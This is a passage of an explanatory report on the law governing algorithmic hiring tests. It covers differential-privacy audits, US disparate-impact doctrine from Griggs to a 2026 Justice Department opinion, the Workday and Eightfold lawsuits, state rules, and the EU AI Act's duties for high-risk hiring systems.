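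Differential privacy can ease the conflict when groups are large. Suppose 4,000 women apply for jobs and 1,200 pass, while half the men pass, so the impact ratio is 0.60. With ε at 0.1, the noise will usually change the count of women who pass by 30 or less, so the published ratio will fall between about 0.59 and 0.62 if the men's figure is exact. If only 40 women apply and 12 pass, the same noise could put the ratio anywhere from zero to more than 1. Even with ε at 1, a much weaker privacy guarantee, the ratio could fall between 0.45 and 0.75.

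A private audit can miss a test's bias against small groups because the privacy method hides their contribution by design. A lecture at the University of Washington lists this among the method's unsolved problems. The people most at risk from a leak are often in groups too small for such an audit to protect them from a biased test.

An employer with few applicants from a group can instead have an outside auditor hold the sensitive information. The vendor sends the auditor scores under code numbers, applicants give their race or disability directly to the auditor, and the employer receives only the ratios. A thief would then have to break into two systems to connect a diagnosis with a name. The auditor can pool several years of results for the same job before reporting, then delete the individual records. But applicants still have to volunteer the information, which many in the pymetrics data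 had not done, and a breach like the one at Paradox.ai gives them even less reason to do so.

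## What the law requires

In the United States, an employer whose test rejects one group much more often than another may have to prove that the test is related to the job. The federal government has stopped enforcing this rule and now argues for a much weaker version of it, but courts and many states still apply it. The European Union regulates the software as well as the decision, and most of its requirements for hiring tools take effect in December 2027.

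### Griggs v. Duke Power and the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina had kept its Black workers in the lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in every other department to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Employees hired earlier without a diploma or a test were doing the same jobs well.

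The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". An employer therefore cannot defend a test by showing that high scorers are generally able people.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies turned this principle into detailed rules, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also contain the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines require an employer to validate any selection procedure that has an adverse impact. The employer can do this by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is a sample of the work (as a typing test is for a typist), or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. A balloon game does not resemble office work, so its vendor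 would need the first or third kind of evidence. A procedure with no adverse impact does not need a validity study, so a useless test is lawful under the Guidelines if all groups pass it at similar rates.

### The three-step burden of proof

In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made it easier for employers to defend their tests by leaving the burden of persuasion with the applicant throughout. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also banned group-adjusted scores. A case now has three steps.

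The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another practice that would work as well with less disparate impact.

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity" and sets no minimum validity, so much depends on how strictly a judge reads the second step. The third step can decide the case when an employer combines several methods. In the earlier example of an ability test and an interview, weighting them 20/80 was as valid as weighting them equally and produced a much smaller gap. An employer who knew this would have trouble explaining why it kept equal weights.

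### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams. On the lieutenants' exam, 58 percent of White candidates passed, against 32 percent of Black and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates, so the impact ratios were 0.54 and 0.34. The city threw out the results because it feared that Black firefighters would sue, and White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued the city.

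In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters whose promotion exam results New Haven had thrown out. It held that throwing out results because of the race of the people who did well is disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no good evidence that it had refused to use an equally valid alternative.

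In *Ricci*, the Court did not object to employers considering fairness to all groups while they design a test. An employer is therefore much safer choosing the weights and the pass mark before anyone applies than changing them after seeing who failed. It is less clear how *Ricci* applies to a developer who uses race data to train a model towards equal selection rates. The training happens before any real applicant takes the test, but its purpose is to change selection rates by race.

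### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reports that the EEOC then dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and stopped funding state agencies that brought such cases. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected that AI tools used in hiring can contain "inherent biases".

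The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had also asked the Justice Department whether the agency's disparate-impact rules were constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) makes three corrections to the doctrine:

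- Employers need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are "presumptively job-related", and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
- Applicants must prove that the practice they challenge caused the gap, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
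- Applicants must prove that an available alternative would narrow the gap and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The reasoning starts from the constitutional rule that the government may not discriminate by race or press others to do so. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, nearly every hiring method puts some group at a disadvantage. If a gap in results alone puts an employer at legal risk, the employer can most easily protect itself by hiring with racial numbers in mind, as New Haven did when it discarded its exams. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

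The office therefore treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. An employer who turns down an equally good and cheap alternative probably wants the unequal result, while one who turns down a more expensive alternative may only want to save money. The office cites as support *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

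The concern about incentives has some basis, since some employers have dropped tests merely for failing the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines are also a heavy burden for a small firm, since the office counts 34 "essential" items in the paperwork for a study that correlates test scores with job performance.

The presumption in favour of tests is harder to defend. Griggs was about aptitude tests and a high school diploma, and the office now presumes both to be job-related. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which introduced its new tests on the day the law took effect. But the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent, and ruled against it because of the effects of its requirements. In 1991 Congress also required employers to prove job-relatedness, and the presumption moves much of that burden back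 to the applicant.

A presumption also treats all tests as equally good. Ability tests have been validated in decades of studies, while some hiring games have never been checked against job performance. If courts extended the presumption to such games, vendors would lose their main legal reason to find out whether the games work.

The office goes further on attempts to reduce a disparity, arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer who moved from equal weights to 20/80 to hire more Black applicants would be breaking the law, even though the new weights predict performance just as well. *Ricci* does not go that far. An employer who makes such a change should record all of its actual reasons, such as better validity or lower cost.

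### What the opinion leaves standing

Employers cannot rely on the Justice Department's announcement that they could use aptitude tests and background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups' results differ. The Office of Legal Counsel opinion behind the announcement guides the executive branch but does not bind judges, and Epstein Becker Green reads it as binding only the EEOC. According to the firm, no court had yet considered the opinion's version of the doctrine and Congress had not changed Title VII, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims in federal court. State agencies can bring them under state law, and New York and New Jersey widened their own rules in December 2025.

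Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed the opinion as clearing the way for hiring on merit. Legal scholars and lawyers see it as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider Griggs. Dubravka Tosic, an economist who analyses data for discrimination cases, advised companies to keep measuring disparities because they would need the data if someone sued. Stefanie Camfield, who advises employers, pointed out that courts are unlikely to hear cases about today's decisions before the president's term ends, and the next administration may enforce the old rules.

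The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims since 2005, because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race.

The Americans with Disabilities Act separately bars employers from using a test that screens out, or tends to screen out, a person with a disability unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also restricts medical questions before a job offer. Because the Act protects individuals as well as groups, an autistic applicant can bring a claim by showing that the test screened them out because of their disability, without statistics on other autistic applicants. Employers must also offer reasonable accommodation, such as a different format or a human interviewer. The ACLU's complaints about personality and emotion tests rest partly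 on this law.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. Every application failed, and he sued Workday in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had reviewed the applications.

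Workday is a vendor, not the employer, so the first dispute was whether Title VII applies to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the plaintiffs depend on disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. In March 2026 she held that the age discrimination law's disparate-impact rule protects job applicants as well as employees (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

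The ruling of 22 June 2026 widened the case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that California's discrimination law can apply to rejected applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools in California. Judge Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. These rulings decide only which allegations the plaintiffs may try to prove.

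The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September. Workday opposed it on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

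The comparison between employers is weak evidence for Workday, because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing wherever they apply. A hundred rejections are also weak evidence for Mobley. Applicants submitted over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Someone with a 2 percent chance each time would fail 100 times in a row about 13 percent of the time. Selection rates by group, for each tool and job, would be much stronger evidence. But Workday points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

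On 28 May, a magistrate judge held that bias-testing data Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction may be confidential, but that the plaintiffs can obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed. The ruling matters to anyone who commissions an audit.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring company Eightfold in January 2026 without alleging bias. They say the company secretly collected data on applicants, including social media profiles and location, and used it to score their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, Eightfold also gave applicants labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before any person read their applications.

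The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders and employers. If the Act applies, applicants must receive notice and give permission, and they can see a report and dispute mistakes before an employer rejects them because of it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues in its brief that it is a software company and does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports. The judge heard the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the end of the summer.

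A score can treat every group alike and still be wrong about one person, a problem that discrimination law mostly doesn't address. If the plaintiffs win, that person could at least use the credit law to correct the facts that went into the score.

### State and city rules

| Place | In force from | Main duty or limit |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit and notice to candidates |
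| California, discrimination rules | October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated systems; agencies may weigh bias testing or its absence |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Notice to applicants and employees; liability for discriminatory effects of AI |
| Texas | January 2026 | No AI intended to discriminate; disparate impact alone is not enough |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Using AI is no defence; fuller notices from October 2027 |
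| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Disclosure, and a right to opt out unless an exception applies |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice and disclosure for important automated decisions |

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. It would have required risk assessments and "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it drops the risk programmes and yearly assessments in favour of notices. The state published draft rules in August, and xAI can renew its challenge once they are final.

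California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025 but signed a revised version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as peer reviews, and the worker must receive written notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). This rule does not cover automated rejections of job applicants. Newsom also signed a separate bill that day restricting workplace surveillance that infers emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

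New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known audit rule, requires employers to publish impact ratios for race and sex but sets no minimum ratio. The audit does not cover age or disability, and an auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. A vendor may also pool results from many employers, which can hide positions that fail the four-fifths rule, as the pymetrics records showed.

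Enforcement of New York City's law has also been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state comptroller found it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing misdirected complaints and superficial checks of published audits. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer in New York should ask its auditor for ratios by position, which the city's law does not require but a court hearing a Title VII case would want.

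### Risk scores in court and the EU's ban

Title VII applies only to employment, so a criminal defendant who objects to a risk score has to rely mainly on the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a police recruitment test, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not forbid a neutral rule merely because it affects one race more than another. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score at sentencing although its formula was secret. Judges must receive written warnings about the score's limits, and they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

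Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A police force could therefore not lawfully single out a resident solely because a model links debt, address and temperament with burglary. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime when objective facts already link that individual to it. A tool that also considers past criminal behaviour usually falls into the Act's "high-risk" class, which is legal but regulated.

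The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance extends this ban to job applicants. Emotify would probably fall outside it, because applicants judge the emotions in pictures and the software does not infer their own. Inferring personality from a photograph is not clearly emotion recognition either, but using it to select staff would be high-risk under the Act.

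### High-risk hiring systems in the EU

AI systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or influence promotion and dismissal are high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so papers written before mid-2026 give the earlier date.

From then on, a vendor must manage risks, check its training data for bias, document the system, and tell customers how accurate it is, including for particular groups where appropriate. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is in use. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role. The Act sets no minimum validity or impact ratio.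 A simple questionnaire scored by adding up points that people set by hand may not count as AI.

Employers in the EU already have duties that the postponement does not affect. EU equality law has a version of disparate impact called indirect discrimination. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it, the employer must show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, a "do not recommend" that recruiters nearly always follow could count as an automated decision, even though they could overrule it.

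### Records to keep

An employer that hires in both places can meet most of these demands with one file for each tool and job:

- the job analysis, and the validity study with its sample, its raw and corrected correlations, and the reason for each correction
- the weights, pass mark and software version, with the date and reasons for each choice and the alternatives considered
- selection rates and group sizes for each step and position, stored apart from recruiters' files (in the EU, data on race and health need a specific legal basis)
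- each applicant's score, the system's logs, the name of the person who reviewed the result, and that person's reason for following or overruling it
- the notices sent to applicants, and each request for accommodation or explanation with the answer
- the vendor's contract, instructions and test results

US federal rules generally require an employer to keep hiring records for one year, and California requires four. Once someone files a complaint, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends.
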